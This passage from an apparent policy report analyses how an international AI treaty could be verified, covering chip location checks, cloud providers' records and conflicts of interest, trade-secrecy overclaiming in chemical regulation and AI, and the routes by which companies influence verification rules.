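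Neither Intel nor Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, appears to have taken a public position on the bill. Huawei has little reason to, because the bill targets American technology, and a foreign customer who refuses to buy a tracked Nvidia chip might buy a Huawei chip instead.

In June 2026, a group of firms that track international shipments of sensitive technology endorsed the bill (Perlo, 2026, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). These firms might sell more services if the bill passed, so their confidence in tracking deserves the same caution as the chipmakers' doubts about it.

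### Location checks on both sides

A treaty would change chipmakers' commercial argument more than their technical one. The Chip Security Act's location checks apply to American chips but not to Huawei's. If a treaty required the same checks on both, buyers could not avoid monitoring by changing supplier, and Nvidia's best-supported objection would lose much of its force. The imbalance would remain, however, unless Huawei's chips contained a location-checking feature that inspectors had tested as thoroughly as Nvidia's.

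Trust would be harder to establish under a treaty than under the Act. The Act requires Commerce to trust the reports from chips abroad, and a reluctant foreign buyer can decline to purchase. Under a treaty, China would have to let an outside system locate chips inside its borders, and in the H20 dispute it objected to an American chip merely on suspicion that the chip could be located. The United States would have similar doubts about Huawei's software. Each government would need to examine the other's design, and both would need to trust the servers that measure the replies. They could run some servers jointly, or each could place its own near the other's declared data centers.

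Location checks would also have to be more precise for a treaty than for export controls. Export officials want to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and locating it to within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide is often enough. Treaty inspectors would want to know whether it is in the declared building. Northern Virginia has many data centers within 20 miles of one another, so inspectors could not use a timing check to tell which of them held a particular chip. Placing the server on the site would not be enough by itself, because a signal crosses a kilometer of fiber and returns in a hundredth of a millisecond, and the chip's own processing time could easily vary by more than that. Timing checks could give early warning that chips had left a region, but people would still have to count the chips.

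When a chip sold to a private firm stops responding to location checks, Nvidia or the Commerce Department can ask the buyer why, and the buyer's government may help. Under a treaty, that government might be the one hiding the chip, so negotiators would have to agree in advance how many unresponsive chips a site could have, how quickly the owner must explain them, and when inspectors could visit.

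Counting and locating chips does not require the power to switch them off. Foster's planned licensing bill would come much closer to creating that power, and if negotiators copied it, Nvidia's warnings about kill switches would fully apply. Neither government is likely to accept a system that might let a rival stop its data centers. A treaty limited to counting and locating chips could ban remote disabling outright, without the Chip Security Act's exception for due process, and let engineers from both sides check the design for any way to do it.

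## How do cloud providers offer their own systems as the means of compliance?

A location check can show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is renting it. The company running the data center knows who its customers are, meters how much computing each one uses so it can bill them, and can cut them off. Regulators would like to use all three abilities. Some cloud providers have offered to help in ways that would make their own records, buildings or software part of the proof that everyone else is complying.

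### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks check their customers' identities and help stop illicit payments. Providers would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify what large customers were doing, and refuse computing to those who broke the rules. Providers already collect much of the data they would need.

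| Information | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Often |
| Chips rented, and for how long | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by running the job less efficiently |
| Code and training data | No | Providers do not normally look |

Billing records are the most reliable of these. They set an upper limit on how large a model a customer could have trained, but they do not show what the customer ran.

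Software could try to work that out from patterns in power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But the researchers who tested them had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups, and conditions in a real data center would be more varied. Even with a 5% error rate in each direction, a provider that screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of which broke the rules, would catch nine or ten violations and wrongly flag about 50 lawful jobs. Somebody would have to investigate every flagged job.

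A customer could also divide a training run among several providers, as money launderers divide deposits to stay below a bank's reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer computes as well as how much, because someone training a large model in stages still needs a very large cluster at each stage. Providers might also have to compare records, which they would be reluctant to do because they compete with each other.

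### Five services a provider can offer

A provider can make itself useful to inspectors in several ways:

- It can identify its customers and report any that rent enough chips for a large training run.
- It can run an approved data center, if the rules allow certain work only at approved sites.
- It can supply the attestation service, which checks the chips' signed statements about the software they ran.
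- It can certify customers, so that a developer shows a certificate instead of admitting inspectors.
- It can sell governments a complete computing service with the required controls built in.

These services differ in how much judgment they leave to the inspector. An inspector who receives a list of large customers can decide which of them to investigate. A certificate contains only the provider's conclusion, and an inspector needs the underlying evidence to question it. An approved data center also brings in business, since developers would have to rent from an approved company or get approval themselves.

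### Microsoft's licensed data centers

In May 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI* proposed that governments license the most capable AI models and the data centers that test or run them. To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, safety design and possibly export-control compliance. Microsoft also suggested that operators report computing use that looked like a large training run and, in sensitive cases, check who was using a model.

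Microsoft would have qualified more easily than most companies, and it offered to help governments decide which models needed a licence and what the requirements should be. But it also wrote that licences need not be limited to hyperscalers, and that a developer could build its own data center if it met the standards. The proposal was therefore not simply an attempt to reserve the market, although a small operator would have found the security standards much harder to afford.

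Microsoft gave the example of a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, which it had built exclusively for OpenAI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in 2019, so with a licence it would have been reporting on a company in which it had a stake. The United States never created the licence.

### The 2024 customer-identification rule

In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model capable of helping hackers. Foreign companies reselling American computing would have had to do the same. A provider would have been exempt from verifying identities if the Commerce Department approved its own programme for deterring abuse.

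The Commerce Department received 522 submissions on its proposed rule, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Amazon Web Services argued that the rule would be ineffective and might drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure computers of their own, according to Friedman's *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024). Google Cloud and Microsoft had asked the department to walk back a Trump-era version of the plan because they already had measures against abuse, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*.

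Microsoft now objected to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (quoted in Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Its 2023 proposal concerned a handful of very capable models, while the draft rule would have made providers identify every foreign customer, including one renting a single server, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. Still, Microsoft was more supportive of customer checks when they came with a licence it had helped to design.

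In a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), eleven trade associations argued that criminals would simply give false names, and that providers do not have ready access to customers' AI training or cybersecurity practices. One signatory's members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, according to i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), so the group did not represent only the largest providers. The argument about false names is a good one for hackers, but a company renting tens of thousands of chips would find it much harder to use a false name. Providers do lack ready access to customers' training methods, but they can estimate the size of a training run from customers' bills. A treaty that limited the size of training runs could therefore work without much of the information the associations said was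 missing.

The associations and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred the abuse-deterrence programmes, which let providers design the controls that would exempt them from identifying customers. The programmes are a sensible response to hacking, but a government would not learn from them who was training what. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) also saw promise in them, but it wanted the department to specify their minimum contents and give providers due process before withdrawing an exemption.

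Researchers at CSET recommended that the Commerce Department go ahead with only customer identification for the time being. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025, and two months later AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal. The department appears never to have finalized either part.

The draft is an imperfect guide to a treaty because it covered only foreign customers. A treaty would mainly need American providers to report on American labs, and Chinese providers on Chinese ones. The associations wanted the AI reports limited to customers from "countries of concern", which would have left out almost every lab an American provider serves. But they would have less reason to fear losing business abroad under a treaty if foreign providers had to file the same reports.

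### Approved companies and approved sites

The January 2025 rule on chip exports, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, let large cloud companies based in the United States or close allies seek a single approval to build data centers in most of the world, instead of a licence for each shipment. In return, a company had to meet security standards, keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the United States and those allies, and put no more than 7% in any one other country.

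Oracle was large enough to seek that approval but still objected to the rule. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president there, argued that it would give much of the world market to Chinese competitors. The 7% limit would have been a particular problem for a provider planning to concentrate its growth in one country. A provider may therefore oppose a rule that gives it preferential treatment if the rule also limits its sales.

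The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, reports that the administration considered the rule too bureaucratic and that no replacement was in place by July 2026. The government was instead negotiating conditions for individual projects, including a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, and data centers run by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Both have controls built in to satisfy the US government, so they are the closest existing examples of a ready-made compliant service.

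Alvarez & Marsal presents the two projects as evidence that verification does not slow computing down, and notes that KAUST's machine ranked 22nd in the world in June. The ranking measures the machine's speed, not whether its controls would detect cheating. The consultancy is the approved security consultant for KAUST's machine, and some of its staff worked on G42's controls at a previous firm. It discloses these interests and says that both projects had unusual advantages, including the backing of heads of state. It also recommends giving outside overseers a permanent role, which would create more work for firms like itself.

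Other measures in 2026 concerned remote use of chips. The January rule on chip sales to China bars unauthorised remote users, so data center operators must control access. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in July, would treat remote use of a controlled chip much like exporting it. A US provider might then have to identify a foreign customer before renting out even one chip, which is much of what the industry resisted in 2024.

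In June, a US export directive ordered Anthropic to suspend two models for all foreign nationals. Alvarez & Marsal reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day because it could not reliably tell every user's nationality. Anthropic was selling access to models, but a cloud provider renting out chips would face the same choice if its records had similar gaps. Good records would let a treaty body suspend one violator without cutting off other customers.

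### The provider's conflict of interest

A cloud provider that reports on a lab under inspection may also own the hardware, train its own models and invest in the lab. Google trains models in its own data centers, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively. In such cases, Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because the provider and the lab both profit from rapid progress.

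Even a provider with no stake in the lab could lose a customer by reporting a violation. At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a tenant with 20,000 chips pays about $43 million a month. If inspectors had a 20% chance of discovering a cover-up, the penalty would need to exceed $216 million for each month of rent at stake to make reporting more profitable. A provider that could quickly rent the chips to someone else would lose far less by reporting, so the temptation to cover up a violation is greatest when demand is weak.

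A provider may also treat its rivals too harshly, or learn too much about them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models. A competing lab that had to declare a large training run to one of them would reveal its plans, and might reasonably ask to report directly to the inspectors instead.

Under a treaty, each provider would also answer to a government that might want to cheat. Heim and colleagues point out that China passed a law in 2017 requiring companies to help its intelligence services, and that the United States passed one in 2018 to help it obtain data its companies store abroad. Beijing would therefore have reason to doubt an American provider's report on an American lab, and Washington would have the same doubts about Alibaba or Tencent.

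Heim and colleagues suggest checking the providers too, through spot checks, a registry of chip sales and protection for whistleblowers. They would also consider licensing providers and limiting the closest partnerships between providers and labs. Whistleblowers may be especially useful when a provider and a lab belong to the same company, because no outside customer or supplier would notice a false report.

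### Why use providers anyway?

The main argument for using providers is that their data already exist, so inspectors could start with billing records while engineers worked on better chips. The cost should be modest, because very few customers rent enough computing to train a frontier model and a provider could ignore the rest. Harack adds that a provider could use the same verification system to demonstrate compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements.

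Customers might also reveal less. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep most of its measurements to itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Inspectors would never see most customers' data, but they also couldn't review the cases that the provider had judged not to be suspicious.

Privacy groups doubt that data are safer with the provider. The Global Network Initiative warned in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, its response to the 2024 draft, that governments would demand the collected data and hackers would try to steal them. This objection applies more strongly to identifying every foreign customer than to keeping records on a few dozen companies that train very large models.

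Providers can also help inspectors catch a lab that lies about its training runs. If a lab declares a small run but its provider billed it for enough computing to do a large one, either one of the records is wrong or the lab must explain what else it was doing. An independent provider would have to falsify its accounts to protect the lab. This safeguard largely disappears when the lab owns the data center, so inspectors should give a company's records about itself much less weight.

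### Checking that a cluster only served a model

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ operations. A lab rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and its cloud provider attests that for 30 days the chips only ran an existing model to answer users' requests. If training would achieve 40% of the chips' top speed, the cluster could have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, twice the limit. The inspector therefore cannot clear the lab based on the cluster's size alone, and would have to rely heavily on the provider's attestation.

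| What the inspector must trust | Independent check that removes the need |
|---|---|
| The cluster contains only the declared chips | Inspectors count them and match serial numbers to the chipmaker's sales records |
| The signed statements came from those chips | Inspectors verify the signatures themselves, and a laboratory they choose tests a few chips picked at random |
| The software can only serve a model | Engineers from both sides read the program and calculate its digital fingerprint |
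| The model is the existing one | Inspectors compare its fingerprint with one the lab deposited when it released the model |
| Nothing else ran between statements | Inspectors demand statements at random times and read their own power meters |
| The cluster did not join a larger training run | Inspectors' own equipment measures traffic on the cables leaving the cluster |
| The logged requests really took place | Inspectors rerun a random sample in a neutral data center |

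For the rerun, inspectors could use a method Harack describes. As the cluster runs, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which serve the same purpose as the log fingerprints described earlier. The lab later brings the data for randomly chosen moments to a data center that both governments oversee. Computers there check the data against the commitments and confirm that the model gives the recorded answers, and the inspectors see only the result. Nobody has yet built such a data center for a treaty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects such a system to take a few years of intense effort, and doubts that industry alone will reach the level of security that states demand in arms control.

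The sample can be small. A secret training run of 10²⁵ operations would take up about 48% of the cluster's time. If the lab has filled that time with false records, checking one random moment has a 48% chance of exposing the run, and checking five has a 96% chance. If the lab spreads the run over 20 clusters of the same size, it needs only 2.4% of their time, and inspectors would have to check about 123 moments across all 20 for a 95% chance of exposing it. These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false record and that the lab cannot predict which moments inspectors will choose.

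The provider's statement could also be true but misleading. A lab can use an existing model to write training material for a new one, and the cluster would then be serving a model, as the provider said. Traffic meters would show little sign of this because text takes up little capacity. Inspectors would have to find out who received the model's output, or negotiators could count this work towards the training limit.

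Some of these checks move trust from the provider to the chipmaker, because inspectors would rely on its sales records and secret keys. Random tests of chips can reveal a faulty design, but they cannot show that nobody has copied a key. The rerun is valuable because it does not depend on the provider's attestation service, although it still needs commitments from hardware that both governments trust. With all these checks in place, the provider's attestation would add little proof. It would still help inspectors decide where to look, and give them a signed statement to hold against the provider if it was false.

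## When is a claim of trade secrecy exaggerated?

Inspectors checking a data center need logs, sales records and sometimes training code, and the company that holds them can respond to any request by calling them trade secrets. This will often be true, since a rival could use a lab's training methods. A company overclaims when it labels information a trade secret, or exaggerates the harm of disclosing it, in order to narrow oversight. A company that withholds too much because it is honestly worried about that harm isn't overclaiming, although inspectors lose just as much information.

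### Why inspectors struggle to tell

Suppose inspectors ask a lab for records of a large training run, and the lab refuses. Any of four things could be going on:

- The claim is false. The lab says the number of chips it used is secret, but it has already given that number to investors.
- The claim is too broad. Four pages of a 300-page log describe a new training method, and the lab withholds all 300.
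- The secret is real, but the check would not reveal it. Inspectors have asked only for a digital fingerprint of the log, and the lab refuses because the log itself is confidential.
- The lab is being cautious. It can't predict what a rival could work out from the log, so it withholds pages that later turn out to be harmless.

A cautious lab has some grounds for its worry, given Daley's warning about what an analyst could piece together from summary reports.

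A lab could make the same secrecy claim to inspectors whether or not its training method is valuable and unknown to rivals. To check the claim, an inspector would have to read the method, which is the disclosure an honest lab fears. The inspector would also need to know what other labs have discovered, which those labs keep secret too.

Inspectors can gather some evidence about whether a secrecy claim is exaggerated without reading the secret. The owner of a trade secret has to take reasonable steps to protect it, so inspectors can ask how many employees can open the file and whether the company has described the method in a paper or to a contractor. They can also use the earlier test of offering a less revealing check, such as a fingerprint of the log instead of the log itself. A lab that refuses the fingerprint just as firmly needs a better reason than the log's confidentiality.

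### When overclaiming pays

Take a claim that would fail if anyone competent examined it. Let *B* be what the company gains by withholding the information, *a* the chance that someone reviews the claim, *F* the penalty if it fails, and *c* the cost of justifying it in the first place. A company that cares only about money will overclaim when

*B* > *aF* + *c*

Suppose a lab would gain $2 million by wrongly withholding a log as a trade secret, because inspectors would otherwise spend weeks following up what they found in it. The lab must spend $50,000 on a written justification, and there is a 5% chance that the claim is reviewed, which would lead to a $10 million penalty. The claim then costs the lab $550,000 on average, so it withholds the log. If the chance of review rose to 20%, the average cost would be $2.05 million and the lab would do better to hand the log over.

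If a company can label documents as trade secrets for free and nobody reviews the labels, it gains by labelling anything it would even slightly prefer to keep private. Honest companies will tend to do the same, because sorting documents takes time. Suppose a lab has 10,000 documents, 100 of which contain secrets, and a lawyer's time to check each one costs $50. Identifying those 100 would cost $500,000, while claiming secrecy for all 10,000 would cost almost nothing.

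The formula holds if the company keeps its gain even when the claim later fails, as it might if the inspection is over by then. If a reviewer can force disclosure in time for the inspection, the company keeps *B* only when nobody reviews the claim, and it overclaims when (1 − *a*)*B* > *aF* + *c*. With a 20% chance of review, this faster disclosure lowers the fine needed for deterrence from $9.75 million to $7.75 million.

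### Confidentiality claims for chemicals

The best records of such claims come from American chemical regulation. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about chemicals, and lets them mark it confidential. EPA officials can still read it, so a claim only keeps it from the public and others, such as state agencies. Those agencies wanted some of it to plan for accidents at chemical plants, according to a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A company might fight harder to keep information from treaty inspectors.

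*Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarises a 1992 study that the EPA commissioned. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group that wanted more disclosure, but the study's figures came from the EPA's own files. Until 1982, the EPA made companies justify confidentiality claims for new chemicals upfront. In about 70% of the notices filed from 1979 to 1982, companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. After the EPA dropped that requirement, the share rose to 92% by 1990. The policy change may not explain the whole rise, because companies may also have learned that the EPA rarely objected.

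Companies could often make a claim by ticking a box and faced no penalty for false claims, whereas EPA staff could face criminal charges for wrongly releasing information. In 2005 the agency was reviewing about 14 claims a year. By Denison's figures, companies filed roughly 1,500 notices of new chemicals a year, and around 95% of them contained something marked confidential, so a claim had at most about a 1% chance of being reviewed. In the model, *a*, *F* and *c* were all close to zero.

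In 1990 the EPA challenged every confidentiality claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and in every case the company withdrew or narrowed its claim. One company had marked its own name and the chemical's identity confidential because it was worried about publicity rather than competitors. A study had found a "highly unusual" health effect, and the company wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern".

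This result does not mean that all secrecy claims about chemicals were exaggerated, because the EPA had picked a category of information that the law largely barred companies from keeping secret, and Denison does not give the size of the batch. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* concluded more cautiously in 2013 that nobody knew how many claims were warranted, since the EPA did not routinely challenge them.

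Companies claimed secrecy far less often under the Toxics Release Inventory, a US programme that collects similar information, than under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In 1988 they submitted more than 70,000 forms to the inventory and made 23 trade secret claims, or about 0.03%. Under the Act, they marked half or more of all the information they submitted as confidential. The inventory required companies to justify every claim and have a senior official certify it, and false claims carried civil and criminal penalties. It also allowed claims for fewer kinds of information, and the two percentages count different things, but these two differences would have to be enormous to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold by themselves.

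Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 2016. The EPA must now review confidentiality claims for the identity of chemicals on the market, and at least a quarter of most other confidentiality claims, within 90 days. Enforcement was poor at first. Schwarz and Denison (2018) examined public files on about 70 new chemicals and found that the agency often accepted claims with inadequate justifications or none. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives the results for claims received between June 2016 and April 2025.

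| Final decision | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 6,483 | 61% |
| Approved in part | 1,168 | 11% |
| Denied in full | 3,042 | 28% |
| **Total** | **10,693** | **100%** |

The EPA rejected at least part of the claim in 39% of the cases it decided, and companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. Some rejected claims may have covered real secrets that the company justified badly. The other 61% passed, which suggests that nearly all the claims challenged earlier failed largely because they were the most doubtful ones. These figures don't show whether companies now make fewer claims.

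The EPA now makes about 1,200 decisions a year, compared with 14 reviews before the reform, though it has since started counting each chemical in a submission separately. At that pace, the 17,364 cases that were still under review would take about 14 years to clear. A treaty inspectorate could build up a similar backlog. If secrecy labels stand until reviewed, a lab could finish a three-month training run long before inspectors reached its claim.

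Reviewers can also be too hard on companies. After the EPA set out new procedures in *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), industry and environmental groups both challenged them in court. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, the American Chemistry Council complained that the rule allowed unlawful disclosure of chemical identities. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that companies did not have to justify their early claims again once a chemical went on sale.

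### xAI and California's training-data law

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from and whether any of it is under copyright. xAI sued before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and arguing that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also claimed that the law violated its constitutional rights.

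On March 4 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not decide whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The appeal was pending in July, when CAIDP expected an opinion later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

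xAI's trade secrecy claim looks too broad, because a high-level summary reveals much less than the dataset does. CAIDP, a nonprofit that supports the law, makes a weaker objection, that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own secret. A company's selection of data can be a trade secret even if every item in it came from someone else. CAIDP also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. They presumably thought they could write a summary without ruinous damage, though their data may be less unusual than xAI's, or their summaries vaguer.

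xAI could support its claim by giving the court a full answer on each topic under seal, with a note on what a competitor could do with it. A note explaining that one unusual source had improved the model would justify hiding that source. If the note on copyright mentioned only the risk of lawsuits, xAI would have no trade secret to protect on that topic. Without such detail, outsiders can't tell whether xAI is exaggerating or has a real secret and has described it badly.

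The European Union has tried to settle in advance how much detail is enough. Under its 2025 template for training-data summaries, large developers must name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content, but need not list every page. When Google agreed that July to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe, but it did not single out a requirement. Regulators can't test such a warning until the company says which disclosure would do the damage, and how.

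### What Anthropic withheld from METR's report

Anthropic has been more specific about what it withholds and why, but its claim is harder to judge. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at the company to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Their main finding, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

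METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

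Some of this would be useful to a rival. A lab that knew what was slowing Anthropic down, and which parts of its research had sped up most, could use that to decide where to put its own researchers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published three weeks before the assessment, said the company could not make compute and training information public and would show it to evaluators instead.

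Anthropic does not seem to have used its redaction rights to suppress criticism. It let METR publish *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. It also let METR say when a redaction mattered to a conclusion, which a company hiding weak evidence would have had good reason to refuse. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. This is weaker evidence because their review was fairly light and drew only on a company report.

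One omission from the August report itself is harder to explain by competition. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company also called it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than twofold. The public would have learned from that sentence that the company was less sure than it sounded, and a competitor could do very little with it. Anthropic may have had another reason to leave it out, since it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low.

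Nobody had the power to overrule a redaction. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also controlled some of what METR saw. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the project Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. Inspectors enforcing a limit on capabilities research would want that check.

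Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get any report, and suggests that Congress should subpoena the full version. Accepting redactions is reasonable when access is voluntary, because a company that dislikes the terms can keep evaluators out. A treaty could make access compulsory, so inspectors would have less need to offer companies a right to redact in exchange.

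In Britain, a House of Commons committee has already asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, calling the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" but accepting that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify (White 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day. He recognised the case for keeping the material out of public view, but argued that Anthropic could show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026).

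Anthropic's answer should reveal more about its motives than the redactions do. The company says it worries that other developers would benefit, but they would not if the committee kept the report confidential. Anthropic could still reasonably fear that politicians or their staff would leak it. It could then offer a reading room where nobody may make copies, or ask the UK AI Security Institute, with which it already works, to read the report on the committee's behalf. If it rejected every such arrangement, the risk of leaks would no longer be a convincing explanation.

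There are other ways to test the claim. An expert who knows several labs could mark which items on METR's list of missing evidence a rival could use. Anthropic could publish some figures as an index starting at 100, which would show the trend but hide the underlying numbers. It could also release the original figures once other labs had published similar methods, since little would be left to protect.

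### Changing the incentive

Each of the usual remedies for overclaiming affects a different part of the model. The table uses the earlier example of a lab that gains $2 million by withholding a log and expects to pay $550,000 for doing so. It shows how strong each remedy would have to be to change the lab's decision by itself.

| Remedy | Effect | Change needed to deter the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Written justification | Raises *c* | Cost rises from $50,000 to over $1.5 million |
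| Review by a neutral expert | Raises *a* | Chance of review rises from 5% to 20% |
| Penalty | Raises *F* | Fine rises from $10 million to $40 million |
| Expiry date | Lowers *B* | Label lasts six months instead of two years |
| Partial disclosure | Lowers *B* | Inspectors get three-quarters of what they wanted |

For the expiry date, the table assumes the lab's gain builds up evenly over two years. For partial disclosure, it assumes the gain shrinks in proportion to what inspectors learn.

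Requiring companies to justify secrecy claims in writing will not deter a lab with a lot to hide, because no sensible rule would make it cost $1.5 million to justify withholding one log. The requirement works better against blanket secrecy labels, since most of the documents they cover are worth little to anyone. It also gives reviewers something to check, provided they send back justifications that lack substance. The EPA often failed to do this in the early years of its reform.

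Judging a secrecy claim may require seeing the secret. A neutral expert can do this for others, but only if judging the claim is part of the expert's job. For one Anthropic report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and covered the redactions in its review. For another, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. Experts also need to be independent of the companies they review, but labs often want to hire people with the right knowledge. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

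Large penalties can hurt honest companies if reviewers make mistakes. If reviewers wrongly rejected one true claim in ten, a 5% chance of review and a $40 million fine would mean an average loss of $200,000 for each real secret a company tried to protect, besides the harm from exposing the secret. Fines also become impractical when a company has a great deal to gain from hiding something. If concealing a forbidden training run were worth $1 billion and reviewers examined 20% of claims, the fine would have to be about $5 billion to deter it.

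Expiry dates on secrecy claims suit AI better than chemicals, where approved claims generally last ten years. In Gan's model, a follower absorbs 11% of what remains of a given lead each month, or about three-quarters of the lead within a year. The figure is only illustrative, but it suggests that many training methods would be safe to show inspectors after a year or so, though weights and chip designs might need longer. Inspectors reading old logs would be too late to stop a violation, but they could still expose it, and a lab that expected to be exposed would have less reason to hide a violation.

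Partial disclosure can help most when *B* is very large, because inspectors can continue without learning the secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention has confidentiality rules for this purpose. An AI treaty could use Scher and Thiergart's chip-hour accounting and count hours with withheld records as unexplained. In the earlier example of a site with 7.2 million chip-hours a month, about 2.8 million unexplained hours would be enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The operator could keep a small project secret and still pass. If it withheld the records for half its work, it would have to show in another way that it had kept to the limit, and inspectors would not need to decide whether its secrecy claim was honest.

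## Through which channels do companies influence verification rules?

Companies can try to influence a verification rule at each stage, from the research behind it to court challenges against it. For a rule allowing inspectors to read a data center's activity logs, research would first show that the logs are useful. Negotiators would then put the rule in a treaty, legislatures would turn it into national law, engineers would decide what a log must contain, and a court might decide whether a company could refuse to hand one over. So far, companies have tried to influence domestic AI rules and export controls in these ways, but not a treaty.

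| Stage | What a company can do | Example from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Fund studies, build the tools | Nvidia's tracking software |
| Government advice | Lend experts, join advisory councils | Technology executives on a White House council |
| Legislation | Lobby, draft text, finance elections | Anthropic's draft safety bill |
| Regulations | Ask ministries for exemptions | Cloud providers' comments on customer checks in 2024 |
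| Technical standards | Write the definitions | Microsoft, Intel and Huawei engineers on attestation |
| Enforcement | Claim secrecy, sue | xAI's case against California |

Companies can influence verification most easily early on, while the field is small. If Fist is right that fewer than 50 people work on the engineering of AI verification, a lab that hired ten of them would employ more than a fifth of the field. By choosing which methods to fund, the lab would help decide which ones were ready when negotiators needed them, even if it never biased anyone's results.

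Executives can also advise governments directly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta joined Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Together they run or fund AI labs, chip designers and cloud providers, and lobbying totals would not include their work on the council.

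Once the rules are in force, a company can challenge inspections in court. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. An American lab could make the same argument against treaty inspectors, and even a weak case might delay a short-notice inspection long enough to defeat its purpose.

### What lobbying reports show

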